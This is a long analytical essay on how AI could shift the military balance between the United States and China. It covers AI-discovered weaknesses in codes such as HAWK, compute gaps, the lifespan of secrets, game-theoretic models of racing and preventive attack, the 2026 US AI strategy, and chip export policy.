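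The best test of the economic argument came in July. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a team of Claude agents found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. An attack using this symmetry cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. That cost is far more than a few hundred dollars but about a fourteenth of the six experts' annual pay.

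Leiden University, one of the institutions that developed HAWK, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026).

Even in cryptography, some results are hard to check. Anthropic's researchers could run Claude's attack on HAWK and watch it recover keys, but its attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES would need about 2⁸⁹ operations, too many to run. Claude found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are still better at producing convincing results than correct ones.

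Earlier in 2026, Google DeepMind tried its mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 open problems. It had some real successes but mostly failed, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. That test came before the autumn's proofs, so current systems would probably do better. A low success rate is tolerable in mathematics, where a wrong proof wastes a little computing time, but it would be ruinous in a programme that had to build and sink a prototype for every idea.

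### Where experiments set the pace

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) explains that codebreaking suits AI agents because its goals are exact and its feedback is immediate, unlike in fields that depend on slow laboratory experiments. Generous and colleagues list new methods of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check, but this is true of only some methods. In seconds, a computer can score software that picks a submarine's faint signal out of recorded noise. But to test a new superconducting sensor, engineers have to make the material, build the device and take it to sea.

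Suppose a sensing programme spends half its time on analysis and design and the other half on building and sea trials. If AI makes only the analysis and design a hundred times faster, the whole programme goes just under twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the programme speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). To make it ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of the work. The tenfold case in the submarine example therefore requires AI to speed up the sea trials as well as the analysis and design.

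AI could reduce the number of trials by choosing better experiments, and robots could run some laboratory work around the clock. Pruet and colleagues report that optimists expect AI to connect distant fields, recheck old results continuously and automate more of the cycle from hypothesis to experiment. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans that supports the point about distant fields. It found that important materials discoveries came more than 50 percent more slowly on average when the researchers who held the separate pieces were several acquaintances apart. An AI system that had processed the literature of both fields could connect the pieces without the researchers having to meet.

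Sceptics doubt that better predictions amount to better science. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could make accurate predictions from wrong theories and so lead researchers to hold on to them for longer. For example, if an AI forecast the ocean's background noise accurately, the navy might see no reason to correct a mistaken account of how a hull produces a signal. Other sceptics point out that science seems to be getting less productive even as the number of papers grows, which suggests that many more papers from AI may not help much. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, has set the goal of compressing the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25.

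The mathematical results of 2026 count against one sceptical claim, that AI can only recombine what people already know and will not find anything important. They don't show how fast an experimental field can move. A useful and cheap first step for planners would be to find out how sensor researchers spent the past ten years. If they spent most of it waiting for materials and ship time, building more test facilities will help more than buying more AI, and the submarines are probably safe for longer. If they spent most of it on analysis, the danger could come sooner, and preparing other ways to retaliate becomes more urgent.

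### What ten times the computing power would buy

If AI speeds up discovery, the country with the most computing power might discover the most. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times an adversary's AI computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

Factoring shows the limits of computing power when everyone uses the same method. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. Eisele reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running at once. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, these GPUs were otherwise idle. But the work grows steeply with the length of the number. By the standard estimate for the best known method, with ten times as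 many GPUs, Weis could factor a number of only about 980 bits in ten days. A 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896.

A better method can help far more than extra chips, as the 67-million-fold gain against HAWK shows. More computing power helps researchers find such methods because it lets them try more ideas. If two countries have equally good AI and one has ten times the computing power, a search that takes the leader a month will take the other ten months. That nine-month lead may be decisive for a codebreaking program, which the leader can use the afternoon they find it, but it would matter much less for a network of submarine sensors that takes ten years to install.

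Computing power might also decide who has good AI. According to Pruet and colleagues, the groups that first reached important AI thresholds had invested most heavily in computing, and progress in mathematics, coding and writing has tended to come at the same time. A country that crosses one threshold first may therefore cross many first. If crossing the next thresholds takes vastly more computing power, only the United States and perhaps China will do it, and other countries could become militarily irrelevant unless they reach some agreement. If it takes little, small groups might develop dangerous capabilities. The CFR respondents were split over how many actors would be able to build frontier AI.

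A modest increase in computing power could produce a sudden jump in advantage. For example, a supply route might look attractive to anyone planning six steps ahead but strand an army at the seventh. A commander whose AI plans eight steps ahead could set such traps, and an opponent whose AI plans only six steps ahead would keep walking into them. Pruet and colleagues think planning ability could cross thresholds like this, which could affect how dangerous a small lead looks to a rival.

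More AI output may not bring power by itself, though. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that American AI chips could already produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They concede that this output had not yet changed the foundations of national power. Either the models were not good enough or nobody had learned how to use them at that scale, much as factories first used electric motors simply to replace a central engine.

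Pruet and colleagues propose two measures to make comparisons between countries more useful. *National Inference Compute* is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver AI output of a given quality, counted for instance in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is how long a government must wait for computing power after deciding to use it for a national purpose. The second measure matters because private companies pay for most of the computing, so a government may have to negotiate contracts, move secret data and take commercial customers off the chips before it can use them.

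An example with made-up numbers shows why a planner would need to know both how many tokens a country can produce and how quickly it can turn its computers to military use. Country A can produce ten trillion tokens a day but needs 60 days to turn its companies' computers to military use. Country B can produce one trillion a day and needs two days. In a crisis that lasts a month, B gets 28 trillion tokens for military use and A gets none. A overtakes B only after about 66 days. Over ten years of weapons research, the two-month delay would hardly matter.

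Both measures would be hard to apply because "a given quality" is hard to define. A thousand answers from a weak model may be worth less than one from a strong model. The measures also leave out the laboratories, factories and trained staff needed to turn an answer into a weapon. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that the most important thing was to get there first and turn AI into real advances as fast as possible.

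If computing power is decisive, a planner should begin with electricity, chips and advance contracts for emergency use. If experiments are the main constraint, the same money would do more in test ranges and workshops. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong path. Advance contracts seem a sensible start in either case, since they cost much less than new data centres and address the delay directly.

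### Secrets about people and secrets about nature

A country could also use its computing power to work out a rival's secrets. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will shorten the time that secrets last. They distinguish "social" secrets, which are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from "technological" secrets, which are facts about the physical world, such as a trick that makes a weapon work.

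AI could guess a social secret from evidence that nobody thought to hide. Fuel orders, cancelled leave and changes in officials' travel might together reveal that a government is preparing for war. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations." A government can respond by varying its routines, planting false clues or changing the plan. The rival is also still guessing what people will do, and they may not have decided yet.

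A government can't change a fact about nature, and anyone clever enough can discover it independently. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, the idea behind RSA, and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it. A capable AI might similarly rediscover a weapon designer's trick without stealing a blueprint or recruiting a spy. The symmetry in HAWK was also a fact of this kind, present in a public design that experts had studied for two years.

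According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan announced that two young researchers with AI agents had spent a weekend reproducing about 80 percent of a quantum-computing result that Google had not disclosed. Kannan was launching a public contest on the same problem, so he had a reason to make the feat sound impressive. Still, the researchers knew that someone had already succeeded, and a rival military might have the same advantage.

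Old secrets are at risk as well as new ones. A rival can copy encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it learns how, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Governments had plenty of warning about quantum computers. Peter Shor published his quantum method for factoring in 1994, and the US standards agency announced its competition for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2016, when a machine able to run Shor's method on real encryption keys was still far off. If AI discovered an attack that worked on ordinary computers, governments might get no such warning.

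Green thinks public-key methods are more exposed than ciphers such as AES, which are deliberately messy and give an attacker little structure to exploit. Public-key methods rest on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied to rule out better attacks. He also thinks the timing is fortunate, because governments and companies are already replacing RSA and can use AI to test the new methods before they depend on them.

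### Progress hidden in a data centre

AI could expose a rival's secrets and hide a country's own progress at the same time, which Pruet and colleagues admit seems counterintuitive. Both are possible because a discovery that once required test explosions, missile launches or a large scientific staff might now require only computers. A country that makes a discovery this way reveals very little, and it may learn what its rival is hiding. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are translating documents or attacking codes.

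The rumours of November 2026 showed how little outsiders know about AI companies' unpublished research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had at least one major unpublished result relevant to codebreaking. This soon grew into rumours of a breakthrough in factoring, and neither company had commented when Newsroom America covered the story on 30 November. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker, found that no laboratory had published a way to break RSA. It added that Aaronson had not seen the work and did not expect the result he knew about to endanger any system now in use. In October, Birch had pointed out that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematics papers included none on cryptography. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had found nothing or had kept its findings secret.

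These are American companies whose employees talk to bloggers. A military programme would probably leak less, and Generous and colleagues conclude that the lack of public breakthroughs "should not provide comfort." They are right that silence proves little, but a planner who treated it as a sign of danger could justify almost any budget, since no evidence would ever count against the threat. Generous and colleagues also suggest a better way to learn what a rival might have found: run AI agents on the same problems at a similar scale. If a large American effort fails to break a code, a Chinese one is less likely to have succeeded, though it still might have.

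If AI shortens the life of secrets, planners should first protect the information that has to stay secret longest. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years and the designs of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. New encryption will not protect copies that a rival already holds, so each year of delay exposes more information. Planners should also stop relying on any weapon that works only while a rival doesn't know some fact about nature. If secrets last as long as before, spies and careless contractors remain the main concern, and planners can change encryption on the existing timetable.

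The threat to submarines is less urgent because a new sensor for finding them, unlike a new way of breaking codes, has to be built in factories and tested at sea, where other navies can watch. Those trials would slow a rival down and give the United States some warning, so a planner unsure about the pace of AI could replace vulnerable codes now and watch for sea trials before redesigning the fleet.

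## Whether an AI lead could be decisive and tempt a rival to attack

A country that could break its rivals' codes or find their submarines years before anyone could do the same to it might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on them. Even a mistaken belief in such a lead could be dangerous, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack while it still can.

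The argument for decisive advantage needs four things to be true:

- AI's capabilities jump abruptly.
- The leading country turns them into usable power.
- Its lead lasts long enough to matter.
- Rivals have no way to offset it.

Analysts who disagree modestly about each of these steps can disagree widely about how likely a decisive advantage is. An analyst who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of decisive advantage at about 41 percent, while one who gives each step 60 percent should put it at about 13 percent.

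### Whether AI improves in jumps

Pruet and colleagues describe three cases. In the gradual case, each increase in computing power adds a little capability, and other countries can adjust as they go. In the abrupt case, the first country past some threshold suddenly gains abilities no other country has, so even a small lead might be decisive. The third case, between these two, is "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and much weaker elsewhere.

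Pruet and colleagues' best argument for jumps in AI capability concerns planning far enough ahead to set traps that an opponent cannot see. There is also a precedent from autumn 2024, when developers found that letting a model reason for longer before answering immediately improved its results on many difficult problems. Pruet and colleagues also cite an economic model in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. That result depends on AGI needing a training run only 2,500 times larger than any so far, and nobody knows whether it does.

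The longer record suggests that AI improves gradually. The largest models now use more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest of 2010, and performance has improved fairly steadily across that range. A sudden gain on a test may also change little outside that test.

The codebreaking results of 2026, such as the attack on HAWK, look most like the spiky case. How much a rival should fear a spike depends on where it appears, because a country can replace its codes more easily than its submarines.

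### Whether the leader could use it

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner: irresistible military and cyber attacks, a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. His list appears in a RAND paper. He cites that paper in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published in September 2025.

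A state could probably use an AI lead most quickly for cyberattacks, since a working attack is already software. States have also won territory before by adopting new technology early. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter, notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But Azerbaijan's opponent had no nuclear weapons, and the region was small.

As Danzig argued, most other kinds of military power depend on how well the armed forces absorb the technology. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm. Someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The officers involved often want different things and hide what they know. Mueller expects major militaries to need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives.

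A country that leads in AI could therefore have an overwhelming advantage in cyberspace but an ordinary army. Its cyberattacks might paralyse a rival for a week, but it would need much more to hold the rival's territory or control its government.

### How long a lead would last

China's shortage of AI chips is the strongest evidence for a lasting American lead. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They found that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

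Their central estimate for Horinger is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger could have from about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Comparing single sites also leaves out the two countries' other computers and those that Chinese companies use abroad.

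The gap in chip production is similarly wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, far less than Colossus 2 has now.

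This gap depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The models themselves are much closer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and several of the best ones are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that the best proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

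The lag depends on the test. On Epoch AI's general index, it has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cyber capabilities, which matter more in a conflict. The best open-weight model on that measure is also Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves.

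A 14-fold gap in computing is compatible with a three-month gap in models. The model gap is how long a follower takes to get a model of similar quality, and the computing gap limits how many copies it can run. If an American model came out in December and a Chinese laboratory matched it in March, Colossus 2 could still run about 14 times as many agents as Horinger. A three-month lead could matter in codebreaking but hardly in undersea sensing. On this evidence, the United States could lead for years in the quantity of AI work, but a lasting lead in quality looks doubtful unless progress becomes so fast that three months makes a large difference.

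### Whether rivals could offset it

Even a large and lasting lead would not be decisive if the trailing country could still inflict unacceptable harm. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a war between great powers could defeat the weaker one by force. Fearon argues that conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

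AI would remove this protection only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would require thousands of steps to work together, and the attacker couldn't realistically test them together beforehand. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, for example, would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

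The target could make an attack harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. It could also put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where foreign navies could not hunt them. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the target could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that neither a "wonder weapon" nor a general shift in power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's AI.

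Fearon's case against invading a nuclear power is strong, but it has two gaps. First, many countermeasures take years to build, and he accepts that AI could weaken a country's existing forces before it adapts, and that efforts to restore them could also be dangerous. Second, a country can lose a great deal without being invaded. China's leaders, for example, might regard a permanent loss of influence over Taiwan, world trade and their neighbours as intolerable.

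### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

The leading country could try to calm its rival by promising not to exploit its future strength. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon explained why such promises often fail. War is destructive, so there is usually some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. But when power is shifting, the rising state cannot bind itself to keep that deal once it becomes stronger. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

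Suppose two countries dispute a gas field that will earn $10 billion a year for ten years. Today, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each $10 billion. Fighting is therefore worth $40 billion to each country, while sharing the revenue equally is worth $50 billion, so both should prefer to share.

Now suppose that, after a year, AI will give one country a 95 percent chance of winning. The declining country could then expect to gain only $4.5 billion from a war that would still cost it $10 billion, so it would have to accept whatever the rising country offered, including nothing. Even if the rising country gave up all of the first year's revenue, the declining country could count on only $10 billion from peace. It would do better by fighting now for an expected $40 billion, although both countries would do better still with a lasting equal split.

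An American promise to share the benefits of AI would face the same difficulty, and a later president could reverse it. A promise is more believable if breaking it would be dangerous. By Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, if China could still destroy American cities after losing the AI race, the United States would have a reason to keep its word on the issues China cared about most.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

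Pruet and colleagues describe two nations that each face a choice. The leader in AI can race ahead or accept an agreement that preserves rough parity. The other nation, which is permanently behind, can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. They call such an attack pre-emptive, though it would usually be called preventive. If AI improves gradually, the trailing nation loses by attacking and can accept the result of waiting. An attack becomes more tempting if AI might soon give the leader a decisive advantage.

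Whether a trailing state does better by attacking or waiting can depend on how likely its rival is to gain a decisive advantage from AI. In a made-up example, the trailing state expects 38 points if it waits and AI proves gradual, 5 if it waits and its rival gains a decisive advantage, and 30 if it attacks now. If *p* is the probability of decisive advantage, the expected value of waiting is 38(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 38 − 33*p*. Attacking is better when *p* exceeds 8/33, about 24 percent. If an attack yields only 20 points, *p* has to exceed 18/33, about 55 percent.

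| Chance of decisive advantage | Value of waiting | If attacking is worth 30 | If attacking is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 33.7 | Wait | Wait |
| 41% | 24.5 | Attack | Wait |
| 60% | 18.2 | Attack | Attack |

The first two rows use the estimates of the two analysts who gave each step of the argument a 60 or an 80 percent chance. If they advised the trailing state and agreed that an attack was worth 30, one would recommend peace and the other war. Their disagreement would matter just as much in the leading country. If the planner in Washington believes that Beijing puts the chance at 13 percent, he can conclude that the United States can race ahead without provoking an attack. The negotiator, if he believes that Beijing puts it at 41 percent, would conclude that racing ahead would risk provoking an attack and that the United States should first offer limits on its own AI.

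The trailing state's decision depends on what it believes, which could be wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI really is. A government that estimated 30 percent when it should have estimated 20 would cross the threshold by mistake. Friedman's surveys suggest that officials make such errors, though he did not study Chinese officials.

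If the trailing state's nuclear weapons guaranteed it 20 points even in the worst case, the threshold for attacking would rise from 24 to 44 percent. Better-protected data centres or a credible threat of retaliation would also make attacking less valuable. Mueller warns that some attacks, such as sabotage or hacking, would take few resources and be hard to trace, which makes them more attractive than an open missile strike.

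Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy work China hoped to copy. This strategy is plausible because Chinese open-weight models are only a short way behind American ones, though China's shortage of chips makes it harder to rely on.

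### RAND's model of the race

A country would more ordinarily respond to a rival's progress by speeding up its own work than by attacking. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a mathematical model of the choice to speed up. In the model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*.

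If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50 percent. Whenever either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, AI that nobody controls, or war between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. This gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and costs it *c*. Both countries will therefore accelerate, whatever they expect the other to do, if

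(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

This race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and accelerating has a shared cost of 10. If only one country accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 percent, leaving the slower country with 30 percent. The faster country gains 0.2 × 60, or 12, which is more than the cost.

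| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 70 each | 48 for country 1; 72 for country 2 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 72 for country 1; 48 for country 2 | 60 each |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. If the shared loss rises to 15, accelerating alone yields only 67, less than the 70 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to be the first to abandon a slow pace. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will still accelerate. Peaceful restraint is then possible but depends on trust, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

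In another version of the model, there are many rounds, AGI might arrive in any of them, and both countries earn income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the income from each round then matters more than the final prize. Two governments that expect AGI next year would therefore find it harder to cooperate than two that expect it in 2045. A country can also deter cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but only if it can detect the cheating.

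The model's results depend on assumptions that security experts dispute. It assumes that both countries have the same information, agree on the size of *A*, *B* and *c*, and have equal chances when both accelerate, despite the gap in chips between them. If followers can copy AGI cheaply, being second might be worth 80 in the example instead of 40. The gain from accelerating alone would then fall from 12 to 4, less than the original cost of 10, and restraint would become possible. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that being second could be better than being first.

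Racing may also look more inevitable than it is because both countries are assumed to suffer the full harm from acceleration, even if only one accelerates and the careful one finishes first. Under that assumption, staying careful makes nobody safer once a rival has accelerated. If building AGI carefully avoided the harm, a country that feared disaster enough would keep to the slower pace whatever its rival did. In the example, it would do so once the harm exceeded 40.

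Neither country can attack the other in this model, so it can't show whether racing leads to war. It is most useful for separating disagreements about the formula from disagreements about the values put into it. The planner and the negotiator might both accept the formula and still recommend different policies, because one thinks the prize is large and the other thinks the danger is large.

### Before AGI or after it

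Experts also disagree about when an AI race would be most dangerous. In her chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She thinks a faster race could be safer if it shortened this period, which she expects to last 15 to 30 years, much longer than the typical respondent to the IST survey expects. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions, which could prevent misunderstandings.

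Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He says companies are already cutting corners. They used to hold some new models back for many months before release, but external testing now typically lasts a few days to a few weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let each company relax its safeguards if competitors do.

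Applied to the worked example, Kreps's worry is that a government that sees little of its rival's progress might guess 15 percent one month and 40 percent the next. The longer this lasts, the more likely one of its guesses is to cross the threshold for attack. Brundage worries that when progress is fast, a government that wrongly guesses 40 percent may act before it discovers its mistake.

Kreps explains the danger well, but her remedy needs more than speed. She assumes that governments and rival companies can observe some of each other's progress, for instance through published tests and the size of their data centres. A race gives both sides reasons to hide this progress. The rumours of November 2026 about secret codebreaking results suggest that outsiders already see too little, even of American companies. Kreps accepts that a country might gain by keeping its secrets while its rival disclosed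 its own, and she proposes small, verifiable steps towards openness.

Fearon is more worried about what happens after AGI spreads. He expects the biggest new threat to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological weapons or to turn a society against itself. Winning the race would not remove that threat, and the United States and China would both have an interest in containing it.

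Mueller also warns that a state that reached AGI first might attack its rivals to stop them from getting it too. It would have the most reason to attack if it expected them to catch up within months, so a short lead, which makes a lasting advantage less likely, could also tempt the leading state to strike.

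## Keeping the peace by staying ahead or by threatening a rival's AI projects

The United States has chosen to race its rivals in AI. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* based on the principle that "speed wins". On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), promising a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

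Other strategists expect rivals to attack rather than let one country get that far ahead. They propose that each side threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let the other dominate. Both approaches rely on strength to keep the peace, and both depend on several assumptions that nobody has yet shown to be true.

### How a lead would deter

The argument for staying ahead is roughly that the United States can take and keep a clear lead in AI, and that its armed forces can turn that lead into better weapons, plans and defences. On this view, rivals will see this, decide that attacking would fail, and hold back rather than race harder or strike before the gap grows.

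Neither document makes this argument in full. The Pentagon's strategy mentions deterrence once, in a line about Project Grant, one of seven projects intended to set the pace for the rest of the department. Project Grant is supposed to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The strategy does not define the second phrase, which may mean pressing a rival in small ways and using AI to judge the response.

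Most of the strategy concerns how fast the armed forces can absorb AI, which is also what Danzig thought mattered most. Suppliers must make their newest models deployable within 30 days of public release. Three million civilian and military staff get access to leading commercial models. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said in a speech that obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that the push also changes who has authority to make decisions.

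The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy doesn't estimate either risk, and the balance between them is unlikely to be the same for every use. If a system that drafts supply orders goes wrong, a base gets the wrong spare parts. But the strategy applies the same judgement to Agent Network, a project that extends from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

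Suppose two more months of testing would cut the chance that a targeting system starts an accidental clash with China from 2 percent to 1 percent. Skipping the tests would make sense only if the delay raised the chance of some equally serious harm by more than one percentage point. Delaying a single system seems unlikely to do that unless a war is already close.

The June memorandum is more careful, requiring military and intelligence AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and giving officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. On this view, control is part of military strength, because commanders will not rely on a system in war if they can't predict what it will do. But the memorandum also calls for the most advanced models to be in use "without delay", and it does not specify which instruction takes priority when the tests take longer than 30 days.

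A lead also deters rivals only if they know about it. Cyberattacks are probably the quickest way to use an AI lead, but revealing that capability helps a rival defend against it. If the United States proved that it could switch off a Chinese radar network, Chinese engineers would look for the flaw and fix it. Data centres are easy to show off, but they reveal only what a country might be able to do, so a nervous rival has to guess at its actual capabilities.

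### How a rival might respond

A rival that sees the lead may not hold back. Chinese planners can read on a public website that the United States wants a decisive and enduring advantage over them. In the earlier payoff example, a trailing state did better by attacking than by waiting if it thought its rival was likely enough to gain such an advantage. China could also copy the Pentagon and cut its own testing. Each country would then face a more powerful and less reliable opponent, and neither would be safer. Good American intentions would not remove this security dilemma, because Beijing cannot count on the next president to share them.

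Defenders of the strategy can reply that rivals are racing anyway. According to the June memorandum, competitors kept building military AI while previous American administrations delayed adoption with bureaucracy. If China's effort does not depend on what the United States does, slowing down would give up the American lead for nothing. Defenders can also argue that a wide gap is safer than a narrow one, because a country that is sure to lose has no reason to gamble.

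Events in 2026 give the first reply some support. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington relaxed its controls on chip exports in January and that Beijing later restricted imports of the same chips. The concession did not slow China's drive to make its own chips. But that drive came after more than three years of American controls, so it may also show how one side's precautions provoke the other's.

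The claim that a wide gap is safer is weaker, because it is about the period after the gap has opened, and the trailing country has the most reason to hurry or strike while the gap is still growing. And if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a country that has them can always threaten unacceptable harm, however far behind it falls.

The United States could reduce the danger by moving fastest on AI that threatens nobody. For example, Enterprise Agents, another of the seven projects, would automate office work. Replacing vulnerable codes would protect American secrets without giving the United States a new way to hurt China. The negotiator might accept a race limited to projects like these. However, the strategy and the memorandum both promote them together with AI meant for attacks, without separating the two.

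### Whether to sell advanced chips to China

The planner and the negotiator both want America to lead, and so do nearly all the people who disagree about selling AI chips to China. One group opposes the sales because it sees China's chip shortage as the strongest reason to expect a lasting American lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced export controls would be the most important factor in whether the world had one leading AI power or two.

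Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years for selling chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recalls that in April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The strategic case for selling is that it keeps China dependent on American chips. Chinese engineers write software for those chips, Huawei loses customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply. Both men had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

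US policy in 2026 drew on both arguments. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now review each application. Exporters must show that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of that product's American shipments, and that the exports will not delay any American customer's order. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models.

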